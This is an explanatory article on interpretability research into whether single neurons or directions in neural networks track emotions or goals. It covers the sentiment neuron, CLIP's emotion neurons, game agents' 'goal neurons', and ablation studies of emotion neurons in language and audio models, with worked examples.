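# Neurons that correspond to goals or emotions in neural networks, and what may change as models grow

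## What it means for a neuron to correspond to a goal or an emotion

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many small arithmetic units called neurons. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, without anyone assigning roles to the neurons, so researchers have to find out afterward what each one responds to. In some trained networks they have found neurons whose values rise with emotional content, and others whose values track the place a game-playing program is heading for. In large language models, the systems behind chatbots, similar patterns tend to spread over many neurons. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reported such patterns for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

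The search for single meaningful neurons has a precedent in brain research. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from electrodes that doctors had implanted in eight epilepsy patients to find where their seizures began. Of 993 units (single cells, or small groups that the electrode could not tell apart), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to quite different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons concept cells.

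The researchers warned against interpreting this as one cell per concept. Some units responded to two different people, and because it was easy to find a cell's preferred picture in a half-hour session, the researchers thought each cell might have several. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the "Jennifer Aniston" cell also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. When OpenAI announced *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* in 2021, it compared the Halle Berry cell to a "Spider-Man" neuron in CLIP, its network for matching images with text. That neuron responded to a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character.

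### Neurons, layers and directions

Suppose a network is processing a sentence about a growling dog, and at the word "growled" it holds two numbers, 1 and 3. A layer (a group of neurons that work on the same input at the same stage) contains two neurons, A and B. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, which training has set, and adds the results. Neuron A has weights −1 and 1, so its sum is −1 + 3 = 2. Neuron B has weights 2 and 0, so its sum is 2 + 0 = 2. Many networks replace a negative sum with zero, so a neuron outputs zero on most inputs. The resulting value is the neuron's activation, and the layer's activation is the list (2, 2).

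Networks that process images arrange many of their neurons in grids called channels. The neurons in a channel all respond to the same pattern, each at its own position in the picture. In a channel for red doors, the neurons with high values therefore show roughly where the red doors are.

Most language models are transformers, in which the layers share a running list of numbers for each word or piece of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back. In the example, the stream at "growled" starts as (1, 3). If neuron A adds its activation to the first number, and neuron B subtracts half of its activation from the second, the stream becomes (3, 2), which the next layer reads. In real models the list has hundreds of entries, or tens of thousands in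 the largest.

Now suppose that neuron A also reaches 2 on storm forecasts, where B stays at 0, and that B reaches 2 on recipes, where A stays at 0. Neither neuron alone picks out the frightening sentence about the growling dog, but their sum is 4 for that sentence and only 2 for the forecast and the recipe. A weighted combination like this is called a direction, or vector, and researchers treat it as one quantity that can be high or low. The property it tracks, here something like threat, is called a feature.

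Directions matter for two reasons. First, networks can store more features than they have neurons by letting features share neurons, which researchers call superposition. CLIP may be an example, since it could often recognise photographs of San Francisco although OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron. Second, Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with the weights that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single entry in the stream to have a meaning of its own.

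### Probes, ablation and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. Researchers collect sentences labelled, say, "frightened" or "not frightened", record the activations for each, and train the classifier to find the weights that best separate the two groups. In the toy example, weights of 1 and 1 with a cut-off at 3 would separate them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dalvi and colleagues used a probe's weights in 2019 to identify the individual neurons that carried a concept.

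If a probe works on new sentences, the information can be decoded from the network, but the network may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks trained on artificial tasks and then probed for properties that the tasks did not require. The probes did considerably better than chance, even for a property distributed as random noise. Probe accuracy was lower in lower-capacity networks, though they did the main task about as well. This makes it harder to compare models of different sizes, because a bigger network may just have more room for information it never uses.

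Simpler methods can also decode emotions easily. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested static word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. Averaging these vectors over a story, with no language model reading the sentences in order, identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8.3 percent for a uniform guess. The stories covered new topics and came from a prompt that banned the emotion word and its synonyms. A successful emotion probe may therefore be detecting little more than which words tend to occur together.

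Ablation means removing a neuron or direction, usually by setting it to zero, and checking which abilities the network loses. In the example, setting neuron A to zero would reduce the value along the threat direction from 4 to 2, and one could then check whether the network still continued the dog story sensibly. If the network gets much worse at frightening text but not at anything else, that is good evidence that the neuron matters for frightening text. If performance doesn't change, the neuron may still matter, because other neurons may carry the same information. Worse performance alone also doesn't show much about what the neuron represents, because removing a neuron with several roles will disrupt several abilities.

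Researchers steer a network by raising or lowering a neuron or direction while it runs. They might add a multiple of the threat direction to the residual stream during a story about a picnic and look for dread in the continuation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats both ablation and steering as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour on a specified distribution of inputs. Strong steering can also push activations to values the network never reaches on its own, so a large effect may be better evidence of what a direction can do than of what it ordinarily does.

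### Four claims about one neuron

When someone reports a "fear neuron" or a "goal neuron", they may mean any of these:

1. The neuron responds to content about an emotion or a goal.
2. It tracks the state of the agent or character that the network is modelling.
3. Changing it changes behaviour.
4. It holds a lasting state of the network itself.

The same claims can be made about a direction. They need different evidence, and support for one does not carry over to the rest.

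A neuron that activates strongly on frightening text might also respond to an encyclopedia article on phobias, although nobody in the article is afraid. That would be enough for the claim about content. Showing that the neuron tracks a character's emotion requires text in which that emotion differs from the content, such as a story where a calm nurse comforts a terrified boy. Sofroniew and colleagues used prompts of this kind for their emotion vectors. When a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, the activation of the vector for that person's emotion rose again in the later layers. In dialogues, they found separate directions for the current speaker's emotion and for the other party's. These directions were not specific to the user or the AI assistant, and also worked for two invented characters.

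Another of their tests shows how hard it can be to tell what a vector tracks. A user writes cheerfully that he has taken Tylenol and his pain is gone, and the researchers change only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. In the later layers, the "terrified" vector was higher for the larger dose, although the user says he feels great. The vector evidently tracked the danger in the situation, or the model's preparation of a worried reply, rather than the mood the user expressed.

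Testing whether a neuron affects behaviour requires an intervention. Even a successful intervention can leave doubt about what changed, because making a model write more about fear is different from making it choose more cautiously. To represent a lasting state of fear, the neuron would have to stay highly active through passages that have nothing to do with fear. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for this kind of signal by training a probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotion or had no occasion to show it. The probe did well above chance on held-out dialogues, but the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little discernible emotional content, so they did not accept it as evidence of a persistent state. Their emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at the current point in the text. The model can still recover a character's emotion from earlier points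 in the text, so it can keep track of that emotion without a constantly active signal.

A "target location" neuron raises the same problems. Suppose a simulated robot was rewarded in training for reaching a lamp, and the value of one of its neurons follows the lamp's position on the screen. The neuron might represent where the robot is going, or it might only detect the lamp. The lamp was always the robot's destination during training, so telling these apart requires testing the robot in a room where it heads elsewhere and checking which place the neuron follows. If writing a false position into the neuron made the robot walk there, that would support the claim that the neuron affects behaviour. To count as a lasting state, the neuron would also have to keep the position after a wall had hidden the lamp, for as long as the robot was still on its way.

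### Internally represented goals

A neuron could pass all these tests and still not correspond to a goal. A robot could follow a rule like "turn towards the marked place" without predicting where the turn will lead. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, set a stricter standard. A policy is whatever maps an agent's observations to its actions, and they define its goals as certain outcomes that it favours. On their definition, a policy represents goals internally and plans towards them when it regularly chooses its behaviour by predicting what will bring those outcomes about.

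Their illustration is PlaNet, an agent that Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built to control simulated bodies from camera images. In one task it has to catch a ball in a cup, and the reward comes only once the ball is in. PlaNet has no network that maps images straight to actions. It works out its current situation from past images and actions, as a compact list of numbers called the state, and then relies on two learned models:

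- a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the next state s from the previous state and the action a;
- a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts the reward r that a state will bring.

At each step, the planner samples many candidate sequences of actions. For each one, it uses the transition model to predict a series of states, then adds up the rewards that the reward model predicts for those states. It keeps the best-scoring sequences, samples new candidates near them, and repeats this several times. The agent then carries out the first action of the resulting plan, receives a new image, and plans again. According to Hafner and colleagues, the planner evaluates thousands of sequences per step.

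In this design, a goal would be in the reward model, which represents what counts as a good outcome, while the transition model makes predictions about the world. Ngo and colleagues use the same separation to show that if the reward model is biased, a better transition model only makes the agent more competent at reaching the wrong outcomes. They count the reward model's contents as goals only if it has learned robust representations of desirable outcomes, and they say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned.

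Most networks in this field have no separate reward model to inspect. A single network that maps observations to actions could still learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans somewhere in its weights and activations. Ngo and colleagues say it is an open question how much existing networks do this, though they expect networks to do it much more over time. To show that a network does this, researchers would need evidence that it represents an outcome, predicts what an action leads to, and chooses an action based on both.

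### Functional emotions

For emotions, the corresponding term is "functional emotion". Sofroniew and colleagues use it for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled after humans under the influence of an emotion and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. The definition requires these representations to influence behaviour, but it does not require a lasting state. They stress that functional emotions do not imply any subjective experience. None of the methods described above could test for such experience, because recording and probing read numbers from the network, ablation and steering change those numbers, and the measured result is always another number or a piece of output.

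Some psychologists think even the modest term is too strong. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, point out that when a person becomes afraid, attention narrows, decisions speed up and the body prepares to act, and that these changes are part of the emotion and persist for a while. In their view, the Anthropic experiments show only that a system has learned to represent emotion concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise describes the current evidence as being about emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

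In a transformer, how much one word draws on earlier words depends on what is in the residual stream, so an emotion direction could in principle shift it. Researchers could measure whether this happens. Part of Goldenberg and Gross's case is that the fixed structure of each pass through the network rules out any narrowing of attention, which seems too quick. But they are right that those who use the term bear the burden of proof, and that a change in what a model writes does not show a change in how it processes everything else.

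Psychologists describe emotions by their valence, which is how pleasant they are, and their arousal, which is how intense they are. Grief and terror are both unpleasant, but terror has higher arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the main directions along which their 171 emotion vectors vary. The first accounted for 26 percent of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15 percent and roughly separated calm states from agitated ones. For the 45 emotions that also had human ratings from an earlier study, the first direction correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. The researchers were not much surprised, since they would expect a simple model of word meanings to produce a similar layout, and they treat the result as a sanity check on the vectors.

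## Recording what single neurons respond to

The most direct way to study a neuron is to run the network on many inputs and record the neuron's activation on each. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used this method to find several neurons whose activations followed the tone of a review, the expression on a face or the state of a game. These networks are old and none is a chatbot, but the same disputes over what a neuron represents come up with newer models, and they are easier to follow when they concern one neuron's activation.

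### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a network on about 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte of text, which in English is nearly always the next character, and the researchers gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network was recurrent, meaning it read one character at a time and updated the same 4,096 units after each. These units therefore had to carry any information from earlier in the review that would help predict the rest.

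The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded the values of its 4,096 units at the end of each review, scaled them to lie between −1 and 1, and trained a probe to predict from them whether the review was positive or negative. They also added an L1 penalty, which worsens the probe's training score in proportion to the combined size of its weights. A unit keeps a weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the probe used surprisingly few units, and found that one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself.

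The distribution of this unit's final values on IMDB film reviews had two well-separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A single cut-off between the peaks classified 92.30 percent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a probe on all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took the small difference to mean that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the network retained.

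The unit's value changed as the network read. Words like "best" and "horrendous" caused large jumps, but it did not just add up such words. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral.

To test whether the unit affected the network's output, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. At 1, the network wrote things like "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, one review ended "A waste of time and money." The control was not perfect, since one negative sample opens with "Great little item" before a complaint about how hard it is to attach to a crib. They printed a few random samples for each setting but did not report how often the text matched the setting.

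"Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment" leaves open why the network put sentiment in one unit. It suggests that sentiment is very useful for predicting the words of a review, and that the architecture might also encourage the network to keep it in one unit. Each unit in this kind of network has its own gates, which scale its value separately from those of the other units, so a property is easier to keep or erase as a whole if it stays in one unit. A transformer's residual stream has no such unit-by-unit gates, so there is less reason to expect a sentiment neuron there.

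Sentiment is also much coarser than emotion. It is closest to valence, and these recordings don't distinguish a disappointed reviewer from a furious one. The network was further limited by its training on product reviews. It did poorly at judging how closely two image descriptions were related in meaning, and on reviews of local businesses, the probe's accuracy improved by little more than one percentage point when the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold.

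### Deleting the sentiment neuron from the probe

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, checked whether sentiment really was concentrated in one unit. Using OpenAI's released network, they trained probes on all the units, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on all the units except the sentiment neuron. They did this for four sets of reviews, with these accuracies in percent:

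| Reviews | All units | Sentiment neuron alone | Sentiment neuron deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (full-length film reviews) | 92.28 | 91.46 | 91.77 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film-review sentences) | 91.76 | 88.52 | 91.87 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52 | 84.52 | 86.96 |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38 | 88.33 | 90.72 |

Out of 1,000 IMDB reviews, half of them positive, guessing would classify about 500 correctly, and the probe on all units classifies 923 correctly. The sentiment neuron alone gets 915, which is 415 of the 423 correct answers gained over guessing, so it is nearly sufficient for this task. It is not necessary, because deleting it only lowers the score to 918. The other units provide 418 of the same 423 extra answers, which means that they and the sentiment neuron largely duplicate each other.

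The neuron does less well on the shorter texts, where it trails the full set by about three points. On the Stanford sentences, it makes nearly 40 percent more errors than the full probe. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 probes on these sentences, each using 100 units picked at random, and most beat the sentiment neuron. Each probe had the advantage of using 100 units instead of one, but the result still shows that the network had spread the information widely. Radford and colleagues were right that one unit could achieve most of the full set's performance on IMDB, but they wrongly inferred that the other units had little to add.

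Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment neuron only from the probe's input, then trained a new probe. The network still ran with the neuron in place, and in a recurrent network every unit can influence the others at the next character. Some of the sentiment information in the other units may therefore have come from the sentiment neuron. Testing whether the network needs the neuron would require ablating it inside the network and measuring the effect on next-character predictions.

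They also tested how long the information lasts. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the probe on all units dropped from 91.76 to 52.17 percent. Adding one word hardly affected accuracy on the much longer IMDB reviews, but adding ten lowered it to 50.30 percent. The accuracy of a probe that used each unit's average over the whole text barely changed. These tests used all the units, so they do not isolate the sentiment neuron, but Radford's team had also described the neuron as tracking the local sentiment of a review. Tracking local sentiment is very different from maintaining a lasting positive or negative state, which an added word or two should not reverse.

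When Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network, a strongly predictive sentiment neuron appeared again, but with its sign flipped, so that high values meant a negative review. Nvidia had found the same in its own reproduction.

### Emotion neurons in CLIP

The sentiment neuron responded only to text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes neurons in CLIP that responded to the same emotion in photographs, drawings and writing. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to give matching outputs for a picture and its caption. The researchers studied the image network, so a neuron that responded to a word was responding to a picture of that word.

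For each neuron, the researchers looked at the dataset images that activated it most and the English words that activated it most when rendered as images. They also used optimisation to adjust an arbitrary starting image repeatedly so that it activated the neuron more strongly. In a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer, they judged 76 percent interpretable and another 18 percent polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. They could not interpret the rest.

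Dozens of CLIP's neurons responded to emotional content. The happiness neuron activated for smiles and for words like "joy". The surprise neuron activated for "OMG!" and for shocked faces, even with most of the face covered. Some neurons responded mainly to something else but also helped to represent an emotion. For example, one that mainly responded to jails also helped to represent "persecuted". Goh and colleagues think CLIP learned to represent emotions because a small change in facial expression can change which caption fits a picture.

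The images that activate a neuron most strongly can give a misleading picture of what else it responds to, so for a few neurons the researchers sampled images from the whole range of activations and had a person label them without seeing the values. One of these, which they called the "mental illness" neuron, activated most strongly for content such as the words "depression" and "psychology". It activated weakly to moderately for ordinary sadness, and its most negative values came from sports, exercise and music events. The top examples alone would not have shown that the neuron also works as a general signal for low mood.

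The researchers point out that these neurons respond to cues and do not necessarily reflect what anyone in the picture feels. Written words can be strong cues. When the team pasted the word "pizza" eight times over a photograph of a chihuahua, CLIP classified the picture as pizza with a probability of 83.7 percent. A happiness neuron that responds to the written word "joy" might well respond to it on a banner above a crying child. Of the four claims set out earlier, the recordings support the claim that neurons respond to emotional content, but not the claim that they track a person's emotion.

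### How CLIP combines emotions

English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, yet CLIP can match pictures to words like "jealous". To see how, Goh and colleagues used an approximate formula for the score that CLIP gives to an image and a caption:

score = (x_imageᵀ W x_text) / (|x_image| |x_text|)

Here x_image is the list of activations in the last layers of the image side, x_text is the output of the text side, and W is a table of learned weights. The denominator only adjusts for the overall size of the two lists. If the caption is fixed, W x_text is a list with one weight for each image neuron, and these weights show which neurons make that caption a better match. The approximation ignores where things are in the picture.

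The researchers computed these weights for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", using emotion words that psychologists had arranged into a "feeling wheel". They then used a sparse classifier to pick the few neurons that best distinguished each word from the others, and removed some irrelevant ones by hand. "Jealous" came out as success plus grumpy, "bored" as relaxed plus grumpy, and "intimate" as a soft smile plus a heart, minus sickness.

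Some invented numbers show how the first of these works. If the success and grumpy neurons both have a weight of 1 for "jealous", a picture of a beaming trophy winner might give 3 on success and 0 on grumpy, for a total of 3. A picture that also shows a scowling runner-up might give 2 and 3, for a total of 5, so "I feel jealous" matches the second picture better. CLIP can therefore represent jealousy as a direction that combines a few neurons, without a dedicated jealousy neuron.

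Since the formula is approximate, the team also checked it directly. They gave CLIP a blank image, artificially raised the activation of the top neuron for an emotion word, and confirmed that the score for that word increased. This intervention was small, and it tested how CLIP scores captions rather than how it recognises a jealous person.

Some of the combinations seem to reflect the habits of people who post pictures online more than an analysis of emotion. The combination for "powerful" included a lightning neuron, the one for "embarrassed" included a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012, and the one for "confident" included a neuron that detected overweight people. When the researchers summarised all the weights with two factors, they roughly recovered valence and arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues later found a similar layout in Claude. In CLIP, the layout came from the weights that the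 text side assigns to emotion words, which fits the view that such a layout mostly reflects what the words mean.

### Game states in the Quake III agent

CLIP takes no actions, so its neurons are unlikely to correspond to goals. Neurons in agents that play games are better candidates. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents to play Capture the Flag, in which each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. The agents played in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena and received only the pixels on their screens and the points they scored.

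The researchers took 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", and trained a probe to read each one from the agent's internal state. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 percent. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random moment when the fact is true above a random moment when it is false, so guessing would score 50 percent. A probe for the same fact scored 70 percent on an agent trained by a simpler method.

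DeepMind also found single neurons for some of these facts. One was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag, and another activated when the other team had taken the agent's own flag.

After about 45,000 games, the information later found in the teammate neuron was present but spread over many neurons. By around 200,000 games, that neuron alone separated the two cases very well. So training a network for longer can move a feature towards one neuron, even when the network stays the same size. This is only one example, though, and the other neurons may have kept carrying the information, as they did in the review network. Retraining the probe without the teammate neuron would show whether they did.

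Both neurons carry information that matters for winning. For instance, a team cannot score while its own flag is missing, so an agent should play differently when that happens. But a neuron that signals a missing flag does not necessarily represent the goal of getting it back. The game also displays the flag's status on every player's screen, so the second neuron might only be responding to that display. A simple test would be to change the display without moving the flag.

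The agents had something closer to a list of goals, but it was outside their networks. Jaderberg and colleagues used an evolutionary process to set the reward each agent received in training for thirteen kinds of game event. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the other team both doubled. The network also learned to estimate how much of this reward was still to come. This estimate indicates how well the game is going, but not which outcome the agent is trying to bring about, or whether the network represents one at all.

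### Social neurons and a "goal neuron"

DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team used the name "goal neuron" for a neuron it found in an agent trained to learn by watching other players (*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, 2022). The agent moves around a simulated landscape containing coloured spheres, called goals. It gains a point for entering the spheres in a correct order, loses one for entering a wrong sphere, and gets nothing for going straight back into the sphere it has just left. The order differs between games, and the agent has to work it out. With five spheres, a random guess at the order is right one time in twelve. But the agent can follow an expert player that knows the order, and when the expert leaves partway through, the trained agent continues the same route from memory.

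The agent's memory consists of 512 neurons. The team recorded them over 200 episodes and trained a classifier to predict from them, at each step, whether the expert was present. A few neurons received more than 90 percent of the classifier's attention, and the team named them social neurons. The classifier could still detect the expert when the team replaced the values of all the other neurons with random numbers.

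The team calls these replacements causal interventions, but it changed only the recordings that the classifier read, not the agent. The replacements therefore show where the information is, but not whether the agent would stop following the expert without its social neurons. These neurons fairly clearly come from an extra training task, in which the network had to output the other player's relative position. A version of the agent trained without this task had no social neurons.

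The goal neuron was number 123 of the 512. The team noticed it by looking at how much each neuron's activation varied during an episode. Its activation jumps when the agent enters a sphere, stays high while the agent remains inside, dips slightly before the agent leaves, and then drops to around zero. This happens whether or not the expert is there. The neuron also fires when the agent re-enters the same sphere, even though the second visit earns no reward.

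The reward seems to affect the size of the response. The spike was smaller when the agent was alone and lost a point, or entered the same sphere twice. Lost points did not have this effect when the expert was present. The team hypothesizes that the neuron fires in anticipation of reward, and so "correlates with decisiveness and intention".

The neuron's timing suggests that it represents a place rather than a goal. If it represented where the agent was heading, it should be active while the agent was on its way, and its activation should depend on which sphere came next. The recordings show neither. The dip before the agent leaves might only mean that it is nearing the edge of the sphere. The smaller spikes also have a simple explanation, because the network receives the previous step's reward as an input. A lost point, or a zero where a point usually arrives, could weaken the activation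 directly without the agent having expected anything.

The expert's effect is harder to explain away. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the 2023 journal version of the work, reports that the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training. An agent following such an expert has reason to expect a point even after a mistake, so the effect fits the team's hypothesis. But a neuron that detects spheres and also receives some input from the social neurons could behave the same way.

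The neuron seems to mark when the agent is inside a sphere, though its response varies somewhat with circumstances, and "goal" is the game's word for a sphere. One test would be to raise the neuron's activity artificially while the agent is between two spheres. If the neuron signals arrival, the agent might turn towards the next sphere without having reached the current one. The team also could not tell whether the agent had memorised a path through the landscape or the order of the spheres. To find out, they suggest moving the spheres at the moment the expert leaves.

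### What recording leaves open

Recordings can rule out some explanations. The goal neuron fired on visits that earned nothing, so it cannot just be a signal that a point has arrived. But as with the robot and the lamp, recordings can only separate explanations that predict different activations on the inputs tested. To tell whether the sentiment neuron follows the tone of the words or the reviewer's verdict, researchers would need an input such as a delighted review that quotes a hostile one at length.

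Searching through many neurons also makes coincidences more likely. If an unrelated neuron has a 1 in 100 chance of seeming to follow some event over a short recording, about 5 out of 512 such neurons will do so by luck, and about 41 out of 4,096. Researchers usually guard against this by testing the chosen neuron on new data. Radford and colleagues did this with their test reviews, and the DeepMind team held back part of its data to test the classifier for social neurons. The case for the goal neuron depends more on plots of individual episodes, although its regular pattern is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

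Recording a neuron on more data would not show whether the rest of the network uses it. Suppose two networks process images layer by layer and are identical except that, in the second, all the weights leading out of one neuron are zero. That neuron has the same activation in both networks on every image, so recording it cannot distinguish them. But in the second network, changing the neuron has no effect on the rest of the network. Radford and colleagues went beyond recording by overwriting the sentiment neuron, and Goh and colleagues did so by raising the activations of single neurons on a blank image. Neither test shows what the network would lose without the neuron. Researchers have since examined this by switching off emotion neurons in current language models.

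## Switching emotion neurons off and on

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 pick out a small fraction of a language model's neurons for each emotion, set them to zero, and measure how often the model still recognises that emotion. If the neurons picked out for anger matter for anger in particular, zeroing them should reduce the model's recognition of anger more than its recognition of other emotions, and more than zeroing the same number of random neurons would.

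### Emotion neurons in audio-language models

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, ran this test on three models that listen to speech and answer in text: Qwen2.5-Omni, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Each model heard a clip and chose the speaker's emotion from five options, including "neutral", so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

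Neurons in these models are slightly more complicated than those in the growling-dog example. Each one computes two weighted sums of its inputs, u and v, and multiplies v by a gate g that depends on u:

g = u / (1 + e^(−u))

output = g × v

When u is strongly negative, the gate is close to zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. When u is large and positive, the gate is close to u. The researchers switched a neuron off by replacing g with 0 and amplified it by replacing g with (1 + α)g, so an α of 0.5 increases the output by 50%.

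They counted a neuron as active whenever its gate was above zero, and recorded how often this happened for clips of each emotion, using only clips that the model had classified correctly. They then compared four ways of choosing neurons from these rates. Some invented rates, in percent, show how much the choice matters:

| | Angry clips | Happy clips | Sad clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron X | 90 | 89 | 88 |
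| Neuron Y | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Neuron Z | 2 | 0 | 0 |

- **Activation probability** takes the neurons that are most often active for anger, so it chooses X, although X is just as active for everything else.
- **Entropy** rescales each neuron's rates to add up to 1 and measures how evenly they are spread, as −Σ p log p. It chooses Z, whose activity falls entirely on anger, although Z is hardly ever active.
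- **Mean difference** takes the distance between a neuron's rate for anger and its average rate. This is 20 points for Y and less than 2 for X and Z, so it chooses Y.
- **Margin** takes the gap between a neuron's highest rate and its second highest. This is 30 points for Y and at most 2 for the others, so it also chooses Y.

With each method, the researchers selected 0.5 percent of the neurons for each emotion and switched them off. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over three datasets. The number before each slash is for the emotion whose neurons were switched off, and the number after is for the other emotions.

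| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probability | −7.62 / −7.33 | +0.27 / −0.55 | −34.62 / −35.30 |
| Entropy | +1.04 / +0.04 | −0.81 / −0.92 | −6.49 / −1.88 |
| Mean difference | −13.09 / +0.19 | −13.63 / −1.27 | −15.17 / −1.96 |
| Margin | −13.50 / +1.75 | −11.65 / +0.44 | −14.63 / +0.70 |
| Random neurons | +0.32 | −0.51 | −0.13 |

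The unaltered Qwen2.5-Omni was right about 46 percent of the time. With the margin-selected neurons switched off, it recognised the target emotion about 33 percent of the time, losing roughly half of its advantage over guessing. Its accuracy on the other emotions barely changed. In Audio Flamingo 3, switching off neurons chosen by activation probability reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing for all emotions, presumably because the model depends on neurons like X for almost everything it does. Switching off neurons chosen by entropy had little effect in two of the three models, perhaps because that method tends to select neurons like Z, which contribute very little.

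Switching off a random set of neurons had almost no effect, but this is weak evidence because many of those neurons probably matter little for any task. The comparison with other emotions is more convincing. The researchers chose the sadness neurons in the same way as the anger neurons, yet switching off the sadness neurons did little harm to performance on anger.

It is less clear whether the model became worse at hearing anger or only more reluctant to answer "angry". Suppose that it originally labels 70 of 100 angry clips and 15 of 100 happy clips as angry. If switching off the anger neurons only made it more reluctant to give that answer, these numbers might drop to 55 and 8. Accuracy on angry clips would fall by 15 points, and accuracy on happy clips might rise slightly, which is the pattern in the margin row. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare how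 much each number fell.

The neurons could also be detecting something that merely accompanies an emotion. Angry speech tends to be loud, so a neuron that responds to loud voices might be mistaken for an anger neuron. Testing it on clips of people shouting with joy would help to distinguish a response to loudness from a response to anger.

Amplifying the neurons had the opposite effect, but a much smaller one. With neurons chosen by mean difference or margin, accuracy on the target emotion rose by 1.9 to 3.4 points, while accuracy on the other emotions fell by less than one point on average. Stronger amplification raised accuracy on the target emotion further but began to disrupt recognition of the others. Zhao and colleagues also amplified the neurons for all the emotions at once, hoping to improve recognition generally. Overall accuracy changed by −4.2 to +2.1 points, depending on the model,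 dataset and amplification strength. They suspect that the emotions compete with each other but have not yet tested this on pairs of emotions.

Neurons that the researchers found with one dataset also tended to affect the same emotion in another dataset. This transfer was least reliable for "neutral", which is perhaps the answer a model gives when it detects no other emotion.

### When zeroing neurons improves accuracy

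Results from text models have been less clear. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) masked different proportions of the emotion neurons in different layers. They concluded from the changes in accuracy that models process emotion in a "multilayered and complex manner".

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, zeroed the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy in Llama-3.1-8B. The model's accuracy at recognising emotions in dialogue rose for five of the six emotions, including by 7.92 points for anger, and fell only for surprise. This is strange because zeroing these neurons should have made the model worse at the task.

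They suggest that other pathways may take over when the selected neurons are switched off. But the selection method could be the cause instead, since entropy also did badly in the audio models. Their formula, as printed, omits the step that rescales a neuron's activation rates to add up to 1. Without that step, a neuron gets the lowest possible entropy if it is active on every word of every sentence or if it is never active. The selected set may therefore include many neurons that have little to do with emotion.

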